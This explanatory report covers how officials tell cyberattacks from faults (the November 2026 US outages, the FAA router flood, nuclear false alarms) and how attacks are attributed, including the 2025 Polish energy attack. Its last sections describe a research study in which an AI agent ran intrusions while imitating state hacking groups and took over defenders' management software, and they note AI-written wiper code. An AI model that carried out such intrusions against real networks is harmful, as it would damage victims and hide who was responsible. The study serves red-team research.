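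Sending an update to a small group of machines first limits the damage if it is faulty. CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages, checks for crashes before moving to the next group, and lets customers choose when to receive them. If the July 2024 update had gone first to one per cent of the machines that crashed, and been stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Updating machines in stages has a drawback when attackers are already using the hole that the update closes, because the last machines to receive it stay exposed for longer. Skipping the stages is also risky, because a patch can itself disrupt a network. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) records that a security patch degraded the US National Security Agency's classified network in November 2026. A sensible compromise is to shorten the stages in an emergency but never to update a main system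 and its backup together.

Limits on automatic action are harder to set. AWS is capping how much equipment a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, because if half the machines look broken at once, the check itself may be at fault. But the cap would be dangerous if the machines really were broken, and a relay that waits too long can let a transformer burn. The Spanish findings suggest correcting the limits and adding short delays where equipment can tolerate them, rather than leaving the decision to a person, who would have had about 20 seconds to make it.

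## How can officials tell an attack from a fault in the first hours?

A blank screen or a flooded network looks much the same whether an intruder or a broken part caused it, and officials usually have to act before engineers know which. Outages in the United States put officials in that position several times between 12 and 17 November 2026. Nobody has published evidence that any of the outages was an attack, but the only public explanation for some of them is still a short phrase from a press office.

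### Six days in November

Microsoft 365, an office software suite, failed first. *NSA Down* (Skinner and Miller, 2026) reports that the outage began on Thursday 12 November and lasted into Friday, and that Microsoft attributed it to a technical issue.

On Friday afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures across the country. The FBI's alert about ARTEX, the AI hacking program, was dated the same day, so an attack was an obvious suspicion. According to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), the White House saw no indication of a "nefarious act", and unnamed sources blamed a network update that had led to a reboot and a crash.

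On Monday 16 November, trouble at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, delayed online transactions at several major banks. Chase blamed a "software bug". United Airlines delayed some flights the same day because of a "technology issue", which it said was unrelated to cybersecurity. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) adds that the pilots' union traced the delays to applications that crews use for messages. Skinner and Miller report a real attack that Monday, in which hackers planted malicious code on websites used by as many as 178 organisations, though nothing ties this to the outages.

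On Tuesday, Apple said that an internal update had caused some outages, and Marriott hotel customers had trouble signing in. The most worrying failure that day was on NSA Net, the National Security Agency's classified internal network. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, reported no immediate signs of a cyberattack and a possible link to software upgrades. The NSA itself announced only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its mission-critical capabilities were still working. Hochstein attributes the failure to a security patch, which goes further than the NSA's statement.

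Officials became more definite over the following days. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". He limited this to what was known that day, and his wording did not rule out a lone criminal. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, ruled out any attacker. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes him as saying that the outages had "nothing to do with a hostile actor or another country".

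A statement on the first evening that there is no sign of an attack is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because a careful intruder leaves few traces and hardly anyone has had time to look for them. The same statement five days later is stronger evidence. The agencies may also have had evidence that they didn't publish.

### A flood from two sites

The FAA failure is the best documented of these outages. The agency directs high-altitude traffic from 22 regional centres, and that Friday the radar feeds and radio links at 17 of them became unreliable. Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports the agency's account that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. An ordinary web server could handle that rate, 200 to 250 a second, but the FAA's older equipment could not.

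The FAA halted departures at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time and let them resume at 8.15 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, so controllers could still follow aircraft and talk to them. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the halt did not directly cause every cancellation.

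Investigators found excess traffic at a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a new router at El Dorado. When L3Harris blocked both sites, the network stabilized. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the problem had begun and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

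In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a network so many requests that it has no capacity left for genuine ones. During the ground stop that the FAA's leader blamed on a badly installed router, air traffic controllers would have seen the same thing on their screens if the cause had been an attack. The flood of traffic also came from two places more than 800 kilometres apart, and it affected both primary and backup lines, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). An attacker who had studied the network would have tried to hit both sets of lines.

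Other facts suggested a fault. Soon after it was turned on, the router at El Dorado began sending its thousands of connection attempts, much like the runaway retries that prolong cloud outages. The flood also ended when L3Harris blocked the two sites, whereas an attacker who controlled other equipment would probably have started again from somewhere else. Neither fact proves it was a fault, because an intruder could have altered the router's settings beforehand or waited for a day when people would blame maintenance. To rule that out, engineers have to compare the settings and logs with what the installer meant to load, which takes time.

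### One router, several explanations

The people involved agree that a router flooded the network but disagree about why. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, sets out the positions of the FAA, L3Harris and the router's manufacturer, Juniper. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, gave Congress fuller accounts in the first two days of December.

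| Who | What went wrong | Where this puts the blame |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, mid-November | A flood of data destabilised old equipment | The ageing network |
| Juniper, November | The router "functioned as it was configured by the installer" | L3Harris |
| L3Harris, 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible, and moving a circuit from copper to fibre made this worse | The equipment, for which L3Harris wants new software |
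| Bedford, 1 December | A technician forced through an installation on a faulty fibre line | The installer and the line |
| Duffy, 2 December | A wrong configuration created a "loop of data", and monitoring was poor | Mainly L3Harris, partly the FAA's own oversight |

Bedford gives the most detailed account. Technicians tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When they tried again on 13 November, the router still had trouble configuring itself because of the fault in the fibre line. The technician went ahead anyway, and the flood then spread from a backup copper line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes this as the preliminary root cause, an explanation given 18 days after the event.

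These accounts could all be partly true, since a badly configured router on a faulty line may also be incompatible with the older equipment it connects to. But each speaker has something to gain. Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA to $50 billion after the halt, so it helps him if the old network looks fragile, and L3Harris has a contract to protect. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate the company's performance and possible misrepresentations about testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomes the investigation and disputes Duffy's claim that it withheld test logs.

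Bedford's explanation, a faulty fibre line in Arkansas, doesn't account for the router in Amarillo, Texas, which was installed some weeks earlier and also misbehaved. According to L3Harris figures in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026), the company had installed 400 of more than 3,600 planned new routers and had 69 in operation. Two misbehaving routers out of 69 suggest a shared flaw, which fits the contractor's account better than Bedford's, unless the Texas router was only reacting to the flood from Arkansas. The senators wrote that identifying the device that failed does not establish why it failed. L3Harris has also not explained why the flood spread across the country or how long it took to trace.

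However, none of the parties has blamed an attacker. L3Harris and Juniper might have welcomed an outside culprit, although a hacked router would have embarrassed them too. There is also a precedent for an innocent explanation. In 2009 a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router, and the resulting outage delayed 820 flights.

### Did hurried repairs cause the outages?

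One explanation for the whole run of outages is that organisations are breaking their own systems as they rush to fix security weaknesses, many of them found with AI. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that finding weaknesses had become dramatically easier but fixing them had not sped up to match. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly described Silicon Valley as moving fast to fix things but still breaking them by accident.

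The idea is plausible, because changes to a system are a common cause of outages. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a month and 1 per cent of them go wrong, causing one failure. If it doubles the number of changes and tests each one less, so that 2 per cent go wrong, it will have four failures a month.

But the organisations' own statements offer the theory little support.

| Affected | Stated cause | Does it fit a hurried security repair? |
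|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A technical issue | Impossible to say |
| FAA | A router installed while replacing copper with fibre | No, this was a long-planned upgrade |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Only if a recent fix introduced the bug |
| Apple | An internal update | Possibly |
| NSA Net | Scheduled routine maintenance | Possibly, though "scheduled" suggests no great hurry |

The largest failure of the week therefore doesn't fit the theory, and for the two that fit best, there are no public details about what the update or the maintenance was for. Clayton's phrase, "maintenance and technical changes", covers all five failures but is much broader than the theory, since it includes work such as replacing a cable, which closes no security hole. Vasant Dhar, another professor at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything and that information was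 coming out in "dribs and drabs".

Companies probably have the missing evidence, because they normally keep records of each change. These would show whether the change closed a security hole, when somebody reported the hole, and which tests the engineers skipped. Until some companies publish such records, hurried repair is a reasonable guess about Apple and the NSA but a poor explanation for the week as a whole. If the guess is right, a rise in AI-assisted hacking would make the first hours harder, because it would lead to more repairs and so to more accidental outages just when officials are expecting attacks.

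### What one piece of evidence is worth

An odd reading counts for more in a crisis because people already expect an attack. Bayes' rule says by how much. It works with odds, the chance that something is true against the chance that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is a fault. Suppose a sudden flood of connection attempts is five times more likely under an attack. On a quiet day, an official might put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 99, which is a chance of 5 in 104, or about 5 per cent. In a crisis, the same official might start at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The flood would raise the odds to 5 to 4, or about 56 per cent.

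So two officials can look at the same flood, reason correctly, and disagree about whether it is probably an attack. Arguing about the flood won't help them much, so they need a different kind of evidence. The most useful is often a list of what has just changed on the network.

Suppose they learn that the flood began shortly after a technician switched on a new router, and that this timing is 20 times likelier if the cause is a fault. The odds of 5 to 4 fall to 5 to 80, or about 6 per cent, even in the crisis. An attacker who knows that maintenance is under way can choose the same moment, which is why the ratio is 20 and not 2,000. (All these ratios are invented. Real ones would have to come from past incidents, and there are few well-documented attacks to learn from.)

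More reports of the same symptom add much less evidence than they seem to. The 17 control centres shared one network, so once the first few had reported trouble, the rest were likely to report it too, whether the cause was an attacker or a faulty router. If the official had counted each centre as separate evidence with a ratio of five, he or she would have multiplied the odds of an attack by five 17 times and become practically certain of one.

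### How unusual is a week of outages?

Many people found the number of outages more suspicious than any single outage. Whether that suspicion was justified depends on how often that many outages happen in one week by chance.

Suppose that major outages happen independently of one another, at a steady average of two a week. This rate is only an illustration. The number in any given week then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k outages is

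P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (with 0! equal to 1).

| Major outages in the week | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 18.0% |
| 4 | 9.0% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% |

A chance of about 5 per cent in any week means an average of two or three such weeks a year, and only about a 6 per cent chance of a year without one.

The result is sensitive to the assumed rate. If one major outage a week is normal, the chance of five or more in a week drops to about 0.4 per cent, or roughly one week in five years. The rate also depends on what counts as major, and people tend to count smaller outages once they are worried. Only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems on 17 November, and in a quieter month the incident might not have been included.

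Independence is the weaker assumption. Companies share suppliers, and many install the same updates at about the same time, so outages cluster even without an attacker. One fault can also look like several, as when Chase's bug caused delays at other banks. Both effects make busy weeks more common than the table suggests.

A cluster is still some evidence of an attack, because a coordinated attack would probably cause one. If it always did, five outages in a week would be about 19 times more likely during an attack than by chance. Someone who put the chance of a coordinated attack in any given week at 1 in 1,000 should then raise it to about 2 per cent. That is enough to justify searching for a common cause, but far from enough to conclude that there is one. When officials searched in November, each organisation gave a different explanation, which lowers the figure again.

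### What settled the nuclear false alarms

Officers in charge of nuclear weapons have faced the same problem with far less time. In each of the three best-known false warnings, and in a later case where launch crews lost contact with their missiles, people answered the urgent question by checking something that did not depend on the suspect system.

| Event | What the officers saw | Independent check | Time taken |
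|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack | Radars and satellites, asked directly, had detected nothing | About 6 minutes |
| US command posts, 3 June 1980 | Missile counts that kept changing | The sensors had detected nothing, and the posts' screens disagreed | Minutes |
| Soviet warning centre, 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles, reported by satellite | Ground radars saw nothing arrive | About 20 minutes |
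| F. E. Warren Air Force Base, Wyoming, 23 October 2010 | Loss of contact with 50 missiles | Security teams reportedly went to look at the silos | Most of an hour |

The checks were quick, but not quick enough to stop some forces from reacting. In 1979, when the training tape reached the live displays, fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines because of a false alarm caused by a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Technicians found the fault only after the error came back three days later.

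In 1983 the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide before ground radar could check the satellite warning, because radar cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon. Tension was high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov still reported a false alarm. He judged that a fault was much more likely than an attack to produce a warning of five missiles, since a real first strike would involve far more, and he did not trust the new satellite system. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. His judgement was sound, but it would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with only a few missiles.

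The 2010 outage resembles the FAA's. Five underground control centres took turns sending status queries to the 50 missiles. A badly seated circuit card made one centre's computer send its queries out of turn, and the resulting noise drowned out the others. Engineers reportedly recognised the pattern from failures at two other missile bases about twelve years earlier. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, later wrote that the crews could not tell at the time whether a hacker had cut the links.

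A second sensor is valuable because if it detects nothing, that is strong evidence against an attack. Suppose an officer thinks an attack is as likely as not, and a working radar would miss one once in 100 times. If the radar shows nothing, the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 100. If a satellite of the same reliability also shows nothing, they fall to 1 to 10,000. This calculation holds only if the two sensors fail independently, which is no longer certain once a single program merges their data.

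Officials used all four checks to answer a narrower question than whether somebody was attacking the network. In 1979, the radars detected nothing, which showed that no missiles were coming but not whether a technician or an intruder had put the false ones on the screen. Seeing that the silos in Wyoming were intact did not explain why they had stopped communicating. In a crisis, the narrower question is usually the urgent one, and finding the cause can wait for days. The FAA did not need to know whether the flood came from a hacker or a router, because halting departures was the safe choice in either case.

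The opposite mistake, taking an attack for a fault, is easier to make without an independent check. While Stuxnet was destroying Iran's centrifuges, the operators seem to have spent months blaming poor parts and their own workmanship.

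## How do investigators establish who was responsible, and does AI make it harder?

Once engineers know that an outage was an attack, investigators still have to work out who was behind it, a process called attribution. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels (tactical, operational and strategic), although people often treat it as a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. In their view, attribution "is what states make of it", because the answer depends on the skill and time a government puts in and on the political stakes.

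The levels roughly correspond to three questions: which machines and tools the attacker used, which organisation was using them, and who ordered the attack. Investigators can have a firm answer to one question and know almost nothing about the next. AI matters most for identifying the organisation, because attackers can use it to imitate or obscure the habits that analysts use to recognise one.

### From a machine to an order

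To find the machines used in an attack, investigators read connection logs, copy the malicious files and note the settings the intruder changed. They then trace the connections from the victim back to the computer that sent the commands, which rarely belongs to the attacker. One server that hackers used against a Polish energy company in December 2025 belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok. ESET, a Slovak security firm, thinks the hackers had probably broken into it. Attackers can also change details inside the files, such as the recorded date on which a program was built.

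To identify the organisation, analysts compare the intrusion with earlier ones. If several intrusions share malicious code, servers and working habits, analysts attribute them to one threat group and name it. The habits are called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and include how a group steals passwords or spreads a program through a network. Someone who wants to frame a group can read about its TTPs in published reports and copy them. Using its servers is harder, because the impostor has to gain control of machines the group is using. But in 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken control of servers used by Iranian hackers.

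Evidence of who gave the order mostly comes from outside the victim's network. It includes intercepted messages, informants, payments, and personnel records that tie an account to an officer. Governments seldom publish such evidence, so outsiders usually can't verify who gave the order. Without that evidence, people rely on motive, which is easy to misread because several governments may want the same thing and criminals may act without instructions. Claims of responsibility are also unreliable, because anyone can make one.

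Investigators usually attach a level of confidence to their judgement. American intelligence agencies keep this separate from likelihood. They use "likely" to mean a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, and "moderate confidence" to mean that the evidence is credible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for "high confidence". An analyst with one good source may think a suspect is very likely to be responsible but have only moderate confidence, because one new document could change the estimate. Security firms use the same words without a shared definition. A statement that "Russia did it, with high confidence" also leaves unclear whether the confidence applies to which machines were used, which organisation carried out the attack or who ordered it.

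### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at wind and solar farms, two heating plants and a manufacturer in Poland. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer emergencies, compared the attacks to arson.

| Target | What the attackers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged the field computers that connect each site to its grid company | Grid companies lost sight and remote control of the sites, which kept generating |
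| A plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 customers | Tried to run a wiper across its network | Security software stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines, and heating continued |
| A manufacturing company | Ran a different wiper | The company lost data |
| A smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people | Stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system | The plant shut down briefly, and customers kept their heat and power |

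Accounts of the danger differ. A Polish minister said the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout, while the prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system had never been at risk. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. But according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the larger plant supplies heat to half a million customers, and the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The British government seems to have described a threat to heating as a threat to electricity, unless it has evidence that it hasn't published.

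The attackers also destroyed much of the evidence. Each wind or solar farm had a firewall that doubled as the entrance for remote maintenance. The attackers restored the factory settings on every firewall that investigators examined, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them. It could say that the attackers had controlled the firewalls, but not exactly how they had first got in. Some of the devices had known flaws, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across many sites, so either could explain the break-in.

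At the larger heating plant, investigators found signs of an intruder dating back to March 2025, nine months before the wiper ran. The activity came in two bursts, one in spring and summer and the other late in the year. CERT Polska thinks the same attacker was probably responsible for both but could not fully confirm it.

### Military intelligence or the FSB?

In January 2026, ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. Western governments identify Sandworm as a unit of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. Dragos was helping one of the victims respond, so it had some evidence of its own.

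On 30 January, CERT Polska came to a different conclusion. It traced the attackers' connections through hijacked servers and Cisco routers, then used commercial records of internet traffic to find more hijacked devices that behaved almost identically. The pattern largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had described in 2025, which belonged to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. American officials had already tied that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which also intercepts communications.

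| Evidence | What ESET made of it | What CERT Polska made of it |
|---|---|---|
| The wiper used at the energy sites | It works much like a wiper that Sandworm used in Ukraine | It has some likeness to Sandworm's tools, but too little to link them |
| The script that spread the wiper | It does the same job as a Sandworm script, though the code differs | It uses a Sandworm technique but shares no code |
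| Servers and routers | ESET could not see how the intruders got in | They largely match Static Tundra's network |
| Choice of target | Sandworm often attacks energy companies and has spied on Polish ones | Static Tundra has a long interest in energy |

Both teams found that the wiper and its script resembled Sandworm's but shared little code with them, and they disagree mainly about how strongly the resemblance points to Sandworm. The script used Group Policy, a standard Windows feature for managing many computers at once, which any intruder with administrator privileges could use. The wiper's list of folders to skip is also slight evidence against copying. It leaves out a space in "program files (x86)", while ESET shows the name spelled correctly in the Ukrainian wiper, and someone who had reused the earlier list would probably not have made that mistake.

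ESET had other reasons for attributing the attack to Sandworm, including that it knew of no other group recently using wipers in the European Union. That is a fair starting point, but it would make any group using wipers there for the first time seem a less likely culprit. ESET also gave a reason to doubt the attribution. In earlier attacks on Polish companies, Sandworm had either spied quietly or disguised the damage as ransomware, and the attackers did neither this time.

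The server evidence seems stronger, since an impostor would have needed access to the FSB group's hijacked routers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with even odds between the two agencies. She judges the wiper three times as likely if Sandworm was responsible, and the servers twelve times as likely if the FSB group was. The odds for the FSB are then 12 to 3, a probability of 80 per cent. If she counts ESET and Dragos as separate evidence for Sandworm, the odds fall to 12 to 9, or 57 per cent. Counting them separately would be right only if the two firms had relied on different facts. If both relied mainly on the wiper, she has counted the same evidence twice.

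The calculation assumes that only one group took part, which may be wrong. ESET confirmed that in 2025 another group broke into Ukrainian organisations and then handed those targets over to Sandworm. It says something similar may have happened in Poland, and its medium-confidence attribution covers only the wiper. CERT Polska found that the FSB group's network was used both to break in and to deliver the wiper, but could not tell whether Sandworm was involved.

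On 13 July 2026, 196 days after the attack on Polish heat and power plants, governments attributed it to Russia's FSB. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* blames the FSB's Centre 16 for the sabotage, and Britain blamed the same centre that day. According to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*, the United States and a dozen allies also warned that Centre 16 was looking for devices with default or weak passwords. The attackers in Poland had used default passwords on many of the field devices, but many other hackers use them too. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations.

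The European Union gave neither its evidence nor a level of confidence. Governments may have intercepted messages that support their conclusion, or they may have relied largely on CERT Polska's work, in which case their agreement adds less support than it seems to. None of them published evidence of who ordered the attack. An FSB centre would presumably want approval from its superiors before risking a blackout in a NATO country, but that is an inference from how governments work.

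MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue that many analysts use, still gave both attributions at the end of July. GDN Online quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that if Berserk Bear was responsible, it had moved from long-term spying to causing damage. Other utilities where the same group has been found would then have more reason to fear sabotage.

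### Three months on one broken controller

The smaller heating plant was missing from the January report because its staff had not recognised the attack. Contractors were doing maintenance when the turbine stopped at about seven in the morning, so staff assumed the contractors had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska, which knew about the other attacks that day, investigated anyway. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* came out in August, after more than three months of work.

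The plant's network logs led investigators to a small industrial controller with a built-in mobile modem. The attackers had wrecked its storage, and a laboratory removed the memory chip but recovered nothing from it. Records of Polish internet addresses ruled out the team's first guess, that the plant had left the device open to the internet. Investigators then learned that the controller held a SIM card for a private mobile network, which the local grid company used to communicate with power plants and wind farms.

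CERT Polska used the mobile operator's records to trace the route back to a router at a wind farm that the attackers had already broken into. The attackers had reset this router too, but its older software had kept the event log. From that log, CERT Polska reconstructed how they had moved from the wind farm into the private network and then to the plant's controller, which still had its factory password. The team knew of no earlier attack that had used such a network to reach industrial equipment.

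Staff at the plant had accidentally erased more evidence. To get the turbine running again, they reset its controllers and reloaded saved copies of the controllers' programs, which deleted the logs. They had little choice in the middle of winter, and the quick repair kept the outage short. A utility can lose less evidence during repairs by continuously copying its logs to a separate machine.

The new findings linked the plant to the attack on the wind farms, because the intruder had come through the same firewall and disabled some of the equipment in the same way. They did not identify the organisation any further, and The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that CERT Polska did not attribute this part of the attack. Three months of work had established which machines the attackers used, and much of that depended on one router with old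 software.

### Two wrong suspects

In February 1998, hackers broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq for obstructing UN weapons inspectors. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and some of the computers were at air force bases that might have supported the bombing. Officials suspected Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

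The FBI traced the hackers within weeks. They were two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had coached them. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise after the Solaris operating system, which had a known flaw that the hackers exploited. The early tracing was correct, since the connections had passed through the Gulf. The mistake was to infer from a nearby machine, the motive and the timing that a hostile government was responsible. A diplomatic agreement averted the bombing that month, so nobody had to decide whether to treat the intrusions as an Iraqi attack.

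The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer planted false clues about who was responsible. On 9 February 2018, the wiper hit the computers of the Winter Olympics organisers in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. The Games' website, ticketing and Wi-Fi failed, and staff worked through the night to restore them. Analysts soon found code that resembled the tools of North Korean and Chinese groups.

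The best evidence that North Korea was responsible was a block of hidden data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file, recording which versions of the tools built it. In one of the files, this block seemed convincing because it exactly matched the block in a file from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, then compared the block with the program itself and found that the tools it listed could not have built the program. An exact match could not be an accident, so they knew that somebody had copied the block in.

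The attackers had disguised their program carefully but left a link to their earlier operations. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the American firm FireEye, traced their servers to a web address that hackers had used in 2016 against American state election offices, which pointed to the GRU. In 2020 the United States charged GRU officers over the Olympic attack, and ESET also attributes it to Sandworm.

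### Five imitated groups, one attacking model

Forging such details by hand takes skill. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could imitate a known group just by following a description of it. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group. The researchers concluded that attribution by tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) is collapsing.

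The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it instructions based on the published profile of one of five groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 (also called Sandworm) from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus. Each profile lists techniques that analysts have seen the group use. An AI defender had half an hour to prepare, and then both sides worked at the same time for about five and a half hours.

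The researchers ran each imitation on two cyber ranges, against two defenders, for a total of 20 runs. One range copied a company network of about 20 machines with few effective barriers between them. The other, called the military range, had about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency, with strong barriers between its parts. One defender was also Opus 4.6, and the other was alias2-mini, a much smaller model from the Spanish firm Alias Robotics.

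The attacker won all ten runs on the company network.

| Imitated group | Machines taken from the Opus 4.6 defender | Machines taken from the alias2-mini defender | Share of observed techniques found in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 71% |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 80% |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 55% |

The fastest complete takeover the researchers describe took 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed it. On the military range, the attacker won none of the ten runs. It took no machines in nine of them and two in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended. The barriers within the network decided the outcome, regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which model defended. Stronger models have since broken into a hardened range at the UK AI Security Institute, so such barriers may not hold as well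 against them.

Balassone and colleagues report that all 20 runs began with network scans and attempts to guess passwords. Differences between the imitated groups appeared only later, when the agent had got far enough into a network to choose among techniques. The agent also used a technique that is in none of the five profiles. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, it took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their machines, and sent its own commands through it.

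### Has attribution by habits collapsed?

The match of 55 to 80 per cent is the share of the agent's techniques that also appear in the group's profile. For APT29, this was 33 of 41 techniques, or 80 per cent. Individual runs covered only 4 to 34 per cent of the listed techniques that could have worked on the ranges, so the agent did not do 80 per cent of what APT29 does. The match also does not measure how likely an analyst would be to blame APT29.

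The percentages compare each run only with the profile that the agent was following. To know whether the imitation would fool anyone, the researchers would also have to compare each run with the other groups' profiles. Suppose an agent imitating Sandworm uses 40 techniques, and 24 of them are in Sandworm's profile, a match of 60 per cent. If 23 of the 40 are also in Lazarus's profile, an analyst could infer almost nothing from the match with Sandworm. Large overlaps are likely because most skilled groups steal passwords and move from one Windows machine to another. A better test would be to give the logs to analysts who didn't know the agent's instructions and ask them to name the group.

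The paper's abstract and discussion are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, the imitations are good enough to be mistaken for the real groups. In the discussion, Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and are too generic to tell apart. The discussion fits the evidence better. It also describes a different danger, because generic traces leave investigators with no suspect rather than the wrong one, as a good forgery would.

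The runs also lacked most of the evidence that mattered in Poland and Pyeongchang. They took place on isolated ranges, where the agent was given an entry point and did not need to hijack routers, rent servers or pay anyone. It had no superiors whose communications an intelligence service could intercept. The researchers report that the agents wrote no custom malware, did not encrypt their control channels and did not try to destroy evidence. The experiment therefore tested attribution by TTPs alone, which CERT Polska had refused to rely on more than four months earlier.

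Seven of the paper's eleven authors give an affiliation with Alias Robotics, which makes one of the two defending models and the software that ran the agents. Another works for the company that supplied the ranges. The paper declares no competing interests, although a firm that supplies AI hacking and defence systems benefits if customers believe such systems can pass for state hackers. The attacking model also drafted each report on the runs and labelled its techniques, though a person checked them against the logs. An early trial with different software gave similar matches for two of the groups, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on one firm's product.

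The experiment is useful as a warning about early evidence. In the first hours of an attack, analysts may have seen only scans and password guesses, which did not distinguish any of the five imitated groups in the experiment. A government that named a culprit from these would be guessing. Anyone can also read the published profiles, so a close match to one is weaker evidence of who was responsible than it was when copying a profile took a skilled team.

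The Polish attack is a real example of AI removing evidence. One function in the wiper used at the manufacturing company had odd, meaningless comments and a style unlike the rest of the program, and CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written it. The team decided that the program had no distinctive features and could not help with attribution. CERT Polska could still work from the servers, however. An AI agent might eventually help attackers remove that evidence too, by setting up a fresh set of hijacked machines for every attack, but the experiment didn't test this.

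### What AI gives investigators

AI can help investigators read evidence faster. Balassone and colleagues had a model turn the logs of each run into a timeline, a list of affected machines and a list of techniques, and a person then corrected the result. Investigators have the same task after a real attack, with far more logs. At the smaller Polish heating plant, though, the slow part was finding any evidence. A model might have suggested the private mobile network sooner, but someone would still have had to get the mobile operator's records and recover the list of events from the router.

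The companies that run AI models may have evidence that no victim has. When an attacker uses a hosted model, the provider can often see the instructions he typed, the hours he worked, the targets he named and the account he paid from. These records are more direct evidence of his intentions than anything he leaves on a victim's network. Anthropic had such records for the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It published few details that would let outsiders check the link to the Chinese state.

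Attackers can avoid leaving these records by running an open model on their own computers. They can also use stolen accounts, whose payment details lead to another victim, as the server in Vladivostok did. A provider may also be in a country that won't help investigators. Most attackers who use ARTEX, the free AI hacking program, connect it to Chinese models, and a Chinese company is unlikely to give its records to the FBI. Provider records are therefore most useful against careless attackers and those who want the best American models.

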